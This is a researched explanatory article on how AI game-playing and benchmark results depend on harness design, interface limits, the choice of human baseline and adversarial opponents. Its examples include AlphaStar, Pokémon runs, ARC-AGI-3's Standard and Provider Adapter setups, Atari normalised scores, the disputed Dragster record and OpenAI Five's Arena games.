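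AlphaStar also had a better view than its opponents. Human players see a small part of the map at a time and must move the camera to see details elsewhere. The version that won in December received data on every unit visible to its side, anywhere on the map. DeepMind noted that AlphaStar shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals, but a person has to spend time and actions on each shift.

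DeepMind tightened both conditions for a later version, which it described in *Nature* in October 2019. This version had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any 5 seconds, less than half the earlier limit. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three factions, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

The new limit still wasn't the same as a human one. A single AlphaStar action could select units, choose an order and pick a target, which the game's own counter may record as three actions, so 22 actions could appear as 66, or 792 per minute. AlphaStar could also select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. The later result is good evidence that the program could outplay nearly everyone without the extreme bursts of actions and the full view of the map, but not that it did so under the same limits on control and perception as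 a person.

In DeepMind's own tests, the camera made the program weaker. These tests compared similar programs with and without the camera, so they are better evidence about the interface than MaNa's win over an early camera version in a single live game.

### What it means to finish *Pokémon*

The early *Pokémon* games are slower. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures, wins eight badges and then beats a champion. Battles pause until the player chooses an action, so a language model has no time limit on its decisions. It has more trouble seeing where the walls are and remembering what it was doing several thousand moves ago. A harness can solve both problems for it.

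| Model and game | What the harness supplied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* (2025) | Screen images, some data from the game's memory, route-finding to a visible spot, notes | Won three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* (2025) | Screen images, data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, helpers for long routes and boulder puzzles, notes | Finished |
| GPT-5, *Red* (2025) | Screen images, data from the game's memory, a map, notes | Finished |
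| GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed* (2026) | Screen images as its only view of the game | Finished |

The first two rows don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at *Pokémon* than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini had a map that grew as it explored, and Claude did not. For this reason, Joel Zhang, the independent developer who built Gemini's harness, warned viewers not to compare the two directly.

Gemini's own two runs have a similar problem. According to Google's report on the model, the first took about 813 hours and the second about 406. Zhang changed the harness during the first run and kept it fixed during the second, so the shorter time doesn't necessarily mean the model improved.

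Route-finding makes an especially large difference. Suppose the way through a cave takes 60 steps. A model with a route-finder only has to choose the exit, and the software works out the steps. A model given only the screen has to find the walls itself. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of getting through without a wrong step is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Most mistakes only waste time, but the lost time adds up over a whole game, and a model that can't remember which passages it has tried may walk in circles.

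So "finished the game" can mean that a model made sensible choices while software handled the navigation, or that the model also navigated from pictures by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's run supports the stronger claim. Anthropic also ran its model Fable 5 on *FireRed* with vision alone, according to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. "Vision alone" describes only how a model learns what is happening in the game. A harness that passes on only pictures can still keep notes or summaries for the model, so a tester has to ask about memory separately.

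A harness can also let the model build its own aids. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) starts the model with no game-specific tools and lets it write its own notes and reusable routines. The model reached early and middle stages of *Red* and *Emerald* about as efficiently as it did with a hand-built harness. A map is evidence of the model's ability only if the model, rather than a developer, made it.

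People have also reported finishing times in different units, such as hours, steps and button presses, and one step may include several presses. Two finishing times are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit as well as the same harness.

### How a harness can make a model forget

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 has been about a harness that gave models too little information. Before each move, a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning, in which it might guess that a blue square is a key and plan to carry it to a door. ARC Prize's official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time.

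The harness also truncated the record, deleting the oldest part once the total passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell and one screen per move, the record holds at most about 42 screens. By its sixtieth move, a model would have lost the first 18 or so, which may well be when it learned what the controls do.

OpenAI changed both settings in July 2026. It switched to retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private thoughts in the record, and compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. A summary can leave out something important, but it can also keep the discovery that blue squares are keys after the screens that revealed it are gone.

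These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about one sixth. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI noticed that the model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start from scratch. The 38.3% score is for both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

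The new settings gave the model better access to its own past but no information about the games. Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, goes much further by having a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games, although it got a second attempt at games where it scored below 80%. So the same model can score 13%, 38% or 95%, depending on the software around it and the number of attempts.

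### ARC Prize's two official setups

ARC Prize first defended its common harness as a way to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, then accepted general settings that every customer can use, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He recognised that different settings could make comparisons between companies less equal, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

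The comparison in that headline was also unfair. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings. Opus 5's 30.2%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), came from an official test on different games at a single level of reasoning effort. It isn't clear which set of games is harder. ARC Prize meant the private games to be harder, but in its testing policy it expects higher scores on the semi-private set than on the public one.

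ARC Prize now recognises two setups in that policy. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's own memory-management features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Neither gives models extra tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, unless ARC Prize says so.

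In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games, at several levels of reasoning effort. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
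| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More effort helped a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to reason at length before every move, while one that keeps it can do so once. Less effort also cost more with the Standard harness, because the model made more moves.

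TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". If the model wrote no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to retain, so most of the benefit there must have come from something else. Compaction and a fuller record of the game are obvious candidates. Identifying the cause would require switching on the adapter's features one at a time.

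OpenAI publicized the higher figure, announcing in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, as TNW points out while admitting that its own early coverage missed this. The like-for-like improvement is therefore eight times Sol's score instead of nearly thirteen times, which is still very large.

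OpenAI also changed the score it reported for Astra, from 98.6% in a draft given to journalists to 99.99% in the live post, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI called such adjustments normal. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and ARC Prize measured 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best effort level. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table has 62.7%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall picture, but a reader who finds two figures for one model needs to know why they differ.

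Newer models show the same gap. Most of the figures below come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. It is so far above Fable 5.2's Standard score that it almost certainly comes from the adapter. The same column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, from the Standard harness, so the list isn't reliable as a single ranking. Fable 5.2's Standard score is also slightly uncertain, because Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported it as 79% in November.

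The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapter. Small gaps near the top mean very little, because ARC Prize reports only one run for each setting. Chance alone could explain why Astra's adapter scores varied by 1.5 points across the four effort levels, in no clear order.

### One setup for everyone, or each model as people use it

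One argument for a common setup is that it stops companies from competing on software instead of models. If one company's memory system is better than another's, the difference in adapter scores may come from that system. Another argument, which The Decoder attributes to ARC Prize, is that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. A plain interface prevents developers from adding help until the harness contains most of the solution.

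Using the same setup for every model can still favor some of them. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. A model that happens to write good notes loses much less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may also have started on unequal terms. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older connection that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

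A setup shared across models can also change over time. According to its posts in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize rewrote its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward and did not retest earlier models. Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5% in May 2026. When scores are that low, a better prompt could account for much of the lead over older models.

The argument for testing each model as people use it is that nobody outside a test would erase a model's memory after every move. Customers buy the model together with its memory features and want to know what the two can do together. But such a test can't show whether the model or the memory system is responsible for the result, and the tester can't see the retained reasoning.

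The case for the adapter is stronger when comparing AI systems with people. ARC Prize's policy aims to give all test-takers, human or AI, the same procedure. The people who set the human baseline remembered their thinking from one move earlier. A person under the Standard harness would be more like someone with severe amnesia who keeps a notebook. Their score would partly reflect their puzzle-solving, but it would depend heavily on their notes.

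The Standard harness is better for comparing models, provided the claim includes the harness's conditions. Fable 5.2's 81.2% supports the claim that it plays unfamiliar games better than GPT-6.2 Astra when both must rely on notes they write themselves. It doesn't support the claim that Fable 5.2 is better at learning games in general, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher when both can use their own memory systems. Both setups include a harness, so neither measures a model on its own.

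The comparison should also include cost, because the adapter made Astra cheaper to run. TNW reports that, on the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that in a maximum-effort adapter run the model used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person. But ARC Prize's policy limits spending on a test to $10,000, and every Astra run in the table cost more than that. If the limit cut short an earlier model's test, that model's score isn't strictly comparable with Astra's.

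### Finding out what each part does

Before changing anything, the tester should list what the harness supplies:

| Part | What to write down |
| --- | --- |
| View | Does the player get pictures, text or data from the game's memory? Can it see anything a person can't? |
| Control | How many actions can it take, how quickly, and can one command stand for many? |
| Memory | What does it keep of its past moves and reasoning, and who writes the summaries? |
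| Tools | Can it run code, find routes or search the internet? |
| Advice | Does the prompt explain the rules or suggest a strategy? |
| Limits | How much time, money and how many moves does it get? |

Whether a part of the interface or harness is acceptable depends on the claim being tested. A route-finder is harmless if the claim is about choosing good battle tactics in *Pokémon*, but not if it is about navigation. The tester can then remove one part at a time, keep everything else the same and run the game again. If removing the route-finder lowers the share of caves crossed from 90% to 30%, most of the original score depended on the route-finder.

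It is hard to change the harness and keep everything else the same. Karten compared two harnesses with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Continual Harness scored 20.54% at a cost of $774, and a harness based on an existing agent called Hermes scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674. Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64, but on those levels it used an average of 15.3 times as many moves as the human baseline, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness.

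Part of that difference comes from the limits on moves. Continual Harness had to stop a game once it had used five times the human number of moves on a level. Hermes had no such limit and could take up to 10,000 moves. The extra moves hardly raised its score, because a level finished with more than five times the human number earns less than 4%. But they raised its cost and its count of finished levels, so comparing scores is much fairer than comparing costs or finished levels.

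Karten also reports that 62% of Continual Harness's moves came from routines the model had saved earlier, and treats this as a main reason for its success. This is plausible, but frequent use doesn't show how much the routines helped. Without them, the model might have rewritten the same code each time and played just as well, only at a higher cost. A run without saved routines would show whether they improved its play.

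Removing parts one at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose a player in a maze game has a map and a page of notes, and finishes 80% of the mazes. Without the map it finishes 77%, and without the notes 78%, so neither seems to matter. Without both, it finishes 20%, because the player could use either one in place of the other. The tester should also remove pairs of parts that could replace each other, such as retained reasoning and written notes. This matters more in elaborate systems. Frieder attributes the high contest scores of one such system to many choices that work together, rather than to any single component.

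Each version needs several runs. If the same setup scores anywhere between 50% and 60%, a fall from 56% to 53% after removing a part is no evidence that the part affected the score. The published result should give the scores with and without the main aids, the cost of each, and the name of the harness next to every number. When a company revises a score, it should also say what changed, as Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, suggested to Forlini after the changes to Astra's figures.

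The tester can also run a much weaker model in the same harness. If it scores almost as well, the harness probably accounts for most of the score. If it fails, the harness is helping the stronger model use an ability it already has. Karten's remark that Continual Harness works best with strong models suggests that the weaker model might fail.

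## Checking the human yardstick

An AI score expressed as a percentage of human performance depends on which people set the 100% mark. The same program, playing the same way, can be rated thirteen times as good as a human when compared with one group of people and less than half as good when compared with another.

### One program and several human scores

Researchers usually report Atari results as a human-normalised score, in which random play counts as 0% and the human player as 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

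score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Subtracting the random score matters because scoring points in some games takes almost no skill. In *Atlantis*, random play earns 12,850 points, or 44% of the human's score. A program with that score has learned nothing, and the formula correctly gives it 0%.

In 2015 DeepMind used this formula to compare DQN, its program that learns from the screen, with a professional games tester on 49 Atari games. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played it about 20 times, up to five minutes each time. The human score was the average score from those 20 or so plays. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. DQN had practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. DeepMind counted 75% of the tester's score as broadly comparable to human play, and DQN reached that level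 in 29 of the 49 games.

These conditions were sensible for comparing two players who learn from pictures alone. But a professional tester is paid to test games and need not be a champion at any of them, and two hours is a short time to learn a game.

*Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, shows how much this matters. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists average scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the tester and 401.2 for DQN. The formula gives

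100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) ≈ 1,327%

The world record is 864 points. If the record replaces the tester's score, the same play is worth

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) ≈ 46%

Later papers changed the comparison in smaller ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports results for games that started partway through a person's game and lasted up to 30 minutes. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses a slightly lower human score and a different DQN result.

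| Comparison for *Breakout* | Random | Human | DQN | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester, original conditions | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Tester, starting from points in a person's game | 1.6 | 27.9 | 303.9 | 1,149% |
| Lower human score used in later papers | 1.7 | 30.5 | 385.5 | 1,333% |
| World record | 1.7 | 864 | 401.2 | 46% |

DQN's score is lower in the third row than in the first, but its percentage is higher because the human score is lower too. Two papers can therefore disagree about how far a program exceeds "human level" even if both calculate it correctly.

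The percentage is least reliable in games where the tester barely beat random play. In *Double Dunk*, a basketball game, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. When games started from moments in a person's game, random play (0%) averaged −16.0 and the tester (100%) averaged −14.4. With a gap of only 1.6 points, each point was worth 62.5 percentage points. DQN averaged −21.6 and scored −350%. An improved version scored 600% while still losing by an average of 6.4 points, and a program that drew every game would have scored 1,000%.

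### World records as the 100% mark

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that beating the tester was not enough to call a program superhuman. They instead set the 100% mark for each of 58 Atari games at the world record listed on the Twin Galaxies website.

On the old scale, Rainbow, a leading program that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%, which made it look twice as good as a person. The median record was about 4,400%, or 44 times as good as the same person. On the new scale, the best program that Toromanoff and colleagues trained, an extension called Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1%, meaning that in half the games it covered no more than about 3% of the distance from random play to the record. It beat the record in four games.

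Even that small number of wins depended on the time limit. The record holders often played for several hours, while researchers usually stopped their programs after 5 or 30 minutes. Rainbow-IQN beat no records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and four with no limit. Three of those four wins were in *Atlantis*, *Defender* and *Asteroids*, which it could play for more than 100 hours with its score still rising. People have to stop to sleep, so these wins show that the program could survive indefinitely but not that it earned points faster than the record holders.

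The records also show why the median is safer than the mean here. On the old scale, the mean record is about 99,300%, more than 20 times the median, mostly because of *Video Pinball*. In that game, random play scored 15,721 points, the tester 17,668 and the record holder 89,218,328, so the record comes to about 4.6 million per cent. Without this game, the mean would fall to about 14,700%.

A world record overstates how well its holder usually plays because it is the best of many attempts, whereas researchers normally report a program's average score. Suppose a player is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100. Their average is 50, but the best of 99 games will typically be about 99. A program that played exactly like this person would average about half the person's record.

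Some records also reflect the limits of the game or its counter. *Breakout* has two walls, and the record of 864 is the score for clearing both, so nobody can beat it. Seven of the 58 records are either 999,999 or 1,000,000, which suggests the players reached the highest score the display could show. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the emulator subtracted a million points when a program passed that mark in *Asterix*, so a program that played almost perfectly could score lower than a weaker one.

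Later programs did much better. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester's scores in all 57 games of the usual set. But in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) notes that Agent57 needed the equivalent of more than 52 years of play, and counts at least 35 world records that no leading program had broken. Another program in the review, GDI-H³, cleared both walls in *Breakout*. It averaged 9,621% of the tester's level, but about two fifths of that average came from *James Bond* alone, and it scored below the tester in seven games.

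In *Learnable Behavior Control*, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 10,078% of the tester's level and beat 24 of the 57 human records, using the equivalent of about 193 days of play. Some of those 24 may be ties, because Fan had earlier defined a broken record to include a tie. The average supports the claim that the program plays far better than someone with two hours' practice, but the 33 games in which it fell short of the best human score rule out the claim that it plays every game better than the best people.

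### The *Dragster* record

Using world records as a yardstick also assumes that someone really set them. *Dragster*, a 1980 racing game for the Atari 2600, had one of the most famous records in video games. Todd Rogers was credited with finishing the race in 5.51 seconds in 1982, and for 35 years nobody matched the time.

In 2017 Dick Moreland, a member of Twin Galaxies, formally disputed the 5.51-second *Dragster* record. According to Engadget's *‘Dragster’ record holder stripped of his title after 35 years*, he relied on an analysis by Eric Koziel, a speedrunner known as Omnigamer. Koziel and another programmer, MrWint, had wanted to match the record, so they took the game's code apart to learn how a car could finish in that time, and found that it was impossible (TASVideos, 2018).

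A proof like this is possible because the software fixes what each input does. The race is short and the controls are simple, so an analyst can follow the car's speed, gear and position frame by frame and work out the best possible series of inputs. The fastest possible time was 5.57 seconds, which a tool-assisted run reached and, according to Stevivor, so did several people playing live. Human players can therefore match perfect play in this game, but the disputed record was 0.06 seconds faster than that.

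Twin Galaxies removed all of Rogers's scores in January 2018 and banned him from its leaderboards. It accepted in a statement, quoted in Kotaku's *Infamous Atari Player Disqualified From World Record After 35 Years*, that times below 5.57 seconds were impossible in normal play. Kotaku also reported that Guinness World Records removed the time a day later.

Rogers maintained that certification by Activision, the game's publisher, was enough proof. Boing Boing (2018) notes that he never provided a recording. Twin Galaxies couldn't find the evidence Activision had used, or anyone willing to say on the record that they had seen it. The analysis shows that the time is wrong, but it doesn't explain how the mistake arose.

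Three organisations had listed the record, but their agreement was little better than one piece of evidence, which had disappeared. Twin Galaxies had relied on Activision's certification, and neither Twin Galaxies nor Guinness had a recording of its own to check.

AI researchers can pass on an incorrect record in the same way. If a list gives a record of 1,000 points when the real best is 500, a program that scores 400 appears to reach 40% of the best human score instead of 80% (assuming random play scores zero). *GDI* (2021) took its records from Toromanoff and colleagues and one other paper, and Fan extended the same two lists.

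The *Dragster* time does not seem to have affected these comparisons. The game isn't on the list that Toromanoff and colleagues published, and they visited the Twin Galaxies site on July 25, 2019, about 18 months after it had removed all of Rogers's scores. This is good evidence that they didn't use his records, but not that all 58 records are sound. Their list gives no record holders or recordings, so a reader would have to trace each score separately. They also had to estimate a few scores. For *Enduro*, for example, the site recorded the distance driven instead of points.

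### Who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation tested a large number of ordinary people on their first attempt, rather than relying on a single tester or a world record. It recruited members of the public with a range of ages, incomes and jobs, and held sessions several times a week at its San Francisco test centre. It didn't mention ARC Prize or AI to them. The technical paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's article on the study reports 458.

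Participants received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Staff asked them to finish each game after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. They could restart the current level as often as they liked.

The bonus led some participants to rush through the games, give up on the hard ones and look for easy ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misunderstanding of the payment scheme, and ARC Prize left these sessions out of the analysis. That is reasonable if the baseline is meant to show what people can do when they try. But it raises the human results, and AI runs get no comparable exclusion. A careful tester would write the exclusion rule before looking at the scores and publish the results with and without the excluded sessions.

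The payment may also have lowered the human results. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed, so many people who failed had probably chosen to move on, which made sense when they could earn a $5 bonus in the next game. Some of them might have solved the game if they had used the full 20 minutes.

The benchmark's score counts moves, but the bonus rewarded people for solving a game regardless of how many moves they took. Some people still restarted a level to find a shorter solution, but others had no reason to avoid a few extra clicks. If a bonus for short solutions would have made people more careful, its absence made the human baseline easier to beat.

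### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize describes every ARC-AGI-3 game as solvable by people with no training. The results for the 25 public games show how much this can vary:

| Game | People who played | People who finished every level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

All five games count as solvable because the rule requires only two people to finish each one. Across the public set, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, most people failed. The claim therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve all of them. No participant tried all 135 games, since a session covered about nine.

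The 100% figure also partly reflects how ARC Prize chose the games. It tested 414 candidates and sent those that failed the two-person rule back to their developers. Because the designers removed every failure from the test, the score is evidence that the rule worked, but it doesn't show what share of all possible puzzles people can solve.

With about ten players per game, luck also affects the results. If only one newcomer in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will solve it, so some very hard games can be expected to pass. The success rates for individual games are just as uncertain. When two of 14 players solve a game, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 43%, and when all ten players solve one, it could be as low as 70%.

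A game can have a low solve rate even when people understood much of it. In bp35, which has nine levels, the ten best players all finished at least six, so they had evidently understood much of the game before they got stuck near the end. In ft09, four people finished all six levels but two finished none, so the difficulty was at the beginning. An AI system that fails the last level of bp35 is in the same position as most people, while one that fails the first level is doing much worse.

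These figures cover only the easier, public games. ARC Prize has not released the same results for the private ones.

### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize uses the solve rate to choose which games enter the benchmark, and players' action counts to set what an AI system must do to score 100%. In April 2026, it changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player's count to the median, so that an unlucky early choice would matter less.

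Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 moves. The old baseline was 24 moves and the new one is 30. An AI system that needs 30 moves would score 64% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one, although its play is the same.

The new rule's effect depends on how many people finish a level. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two in the middle, so the baseline is the third-best of four players or the sixth-best of ten. With two or three finishers, the baseline is still the second-best player, so the rule makes no difference to the last level of bp35, which only two people finished. It helps most in games like r11l, where the baseline for the last level moves from second place to sixth. ARC Prize reports that the change, together with a higher cap on level scores, raised overall results by only about half a percentage point.

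The "median player" is also the median only of people who finished the level, so those who got stuck have no effect on the baseline. If ten people try a level and four finish, the baseline is the third-best of the ten. On late levels, the AI system has to match the middle of a group that no longer includes the weaker players.

This is why an average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A low human score makes OpenAI's own models look better, and the company gave no details of the calculation, but the estimate is plausible. In ft09, two of the ten players finished no levels and four others stopped after one to three. Even if all ten had used as few moves as the baseline requires, their average would have been only 46%.

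GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings looks like less than half of human ability when measured against 100%, but it is about 80% of the average tester's estimated score of 48%. Using that estimate, ARC Prize's launch comparison would have been 48% for people against less than 1% for AI, which is still a very large gap. A later model that scores near 100% has matched the middle of the successful players on almost every level, which is far more than an average person does.

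### What to publish with a human baseline

A phrase such as "human level" says very little about the people behind it. The Atari tester and the ARC-AGI-3 panel differ in almost every respect:

| What to state | Atari tester | ARC-AGI-3 panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | One professional games tester | Members of the public in San Francisco, at least ten for each public game |
| Practice | About two hours on each game | None on the game they were playing |
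| Conditions | Games of up to five minutes, with no sound, pausing or saving | Up to 30 minutes, with restarts of the current level |
| Figure used as 100% | Average of about 20 games | Median number of moves among those who finished the level |
| Results the figure leaves out | The differences between one player and another | People who failed the level, and sessions in which people rushed |

The report should also say what the players were paid for, what they knew about the scoring, and how many people started and how many finished. If the baseline is a world record, the report should name the holder and the date, link to a recording, and say whether the player used a real console or an emulator.

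The most useful addition is a second human score. A report could list a *Breakout* result with both the tester's 31.8 points and the record of 864, and an ARC-AGI-3 result with both the 100% mark and the average person's score. Where enough people have played, it can give the percentage of them the AI system beat, as DeepMind did when it placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of active *StarCraft II* players. That percentage doesn't depend on a random player's score or on how far ahead the winner was, but it still depends on who the other players were.

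## Checking the score against opponents who look for weaknesses

Opponents matter most when the score is a win rate, because they can study a player and adapt to it. A program that wins 99% of its games may be strong in every situation, or it may have a serious weakness that hardly anyone has found. Its record looks the same in both cases until more opponents learn about the weakness.

### How an average hides a weakness

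Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time, but one strategy beats the program in 90% of games. If *p* is the share of opponents who use that strategy, then

win rate = 0.99 × (1 − *p*) + 0.10 × *p*

| Opponents who use the strategy | Program's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 90.1% |
| 50% | 54.5% |
| All | 10.0% |

When 1% of opponents know the strategy, the program's win rate falls by less than one percentage point, a drop that could easily be due to chance over a couple of hundred games. When all of them know it, the program loses nine games in ten, although it plays exactly as before.

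Researchers call a player's worst case its exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against perfect play. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against opponents who choose at random, this player wins as often as it loses. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses only a quarter.

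Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go or *StarCraft II*. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a successful attack gives only a minimum for exploitability. The true worst case may be worse, so the tester has to keep looking for stronger attacks.

### Four days against the public

A crowd of players can find weaknesses that a few strong opponents miss. In 2017, OpenAI built a program for one-on-one games of *Dota 2*. Sumail, a top professional in that format, lost to it 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at an event try to beat it by any means. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that they played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player repeatedly lured the program's creeps (computer-controlled soldiers) into a chase around the map, until dozens were following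 and the program's undefended tower fell.

OpenAI Five, its successor, played the full five-against-five game, in which each team tries to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists two restrictions. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters, or heroes, and could not use items that let one player control several units at once. These limits reduced the surprises opponents could prepare. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the system's play with the added heroes had reached only about the level of the top 5% of players, well short of professionals.

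On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. Five days later, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) wanted to find out how far people could exploit the program and whether they could reliably beat it. Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, players' slang for a trick that takes little skill, that the program handled badly.

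| Measure | Arena result |
| --- | --- |
| Games OpenAI Five won | 7,215 of 7,257 (99.4%) |
| Games it won, leaving out those its opponents abandoned | 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%) |
| Teams that never beat it | 3,164 of 3,193 (99.1%) |
| Most games in a row that one team won | 10 |

The first three figures are nearly the same, and the fourth could not be predicted from any of them. Some teams quit as soon as they saw which heroes each side had, and Berner and colleagues counted these games as wins. Teams played only a little more than two games on average, which is hardly enough to notice a weakness, let alone practise exploiting it.

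One team won ten of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. A single win could be luck or a very good day, but ten in a row are hard to explain that way, because even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning ten particular games in a row.

According to ONE Esports, the players spread out, attacked buildings and avoided large fights. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base, because buildings in *Dota 2* are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before OpenAI Five reacted.

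These tactics avoided the large group battles that OpenAI Five relied on. Players who used the creep chase in 2017 had also won without a direct fight. OpenAI Five had trained entirely against current and earlier copies of itself, so it had probably rarely met a team that hid instead of fighting. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so the human team could also repeat whatever worked.

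Greg Brockman of OpenAI drew a more favourable conclusion. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, he points out that the *Dota 2* community worked together to catalogue weaknesses, yet nobody found the easy exploits that hand-written bots suffer from. His point is fair, since the people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, far above that of ordinary players, and their winning strategies evidently took skill.

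But Arena lasted only four days, and OpenAI then retired the program from competition, so nobody knows how it would have done after a month. The 99.4% win rate would be possible even if some strategy beat the program nine times in ten, as long as teams used it in no more than about 47 of the 7,257 games. Brockman himself called the program's fixed scripts, including those for buying items, a clear weakness that more training would not change.

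By June 2019 OpenAI had trained a new version of OpenAI Five from scratch, and it beat the old one in more than 98% of games. The new version may have been better all round, but the old version's win rate still fell from over 99% against one set of opponents to under 2% against another.

### How MaNa beat AlphaStar

AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa in December 2018 was a worse test for weaknesses than it looks, because MaNa faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game. DeepMind trained these versions, which it called agents, separately, so a bad habit that MaNa noticed in one agent might not appear in the next.

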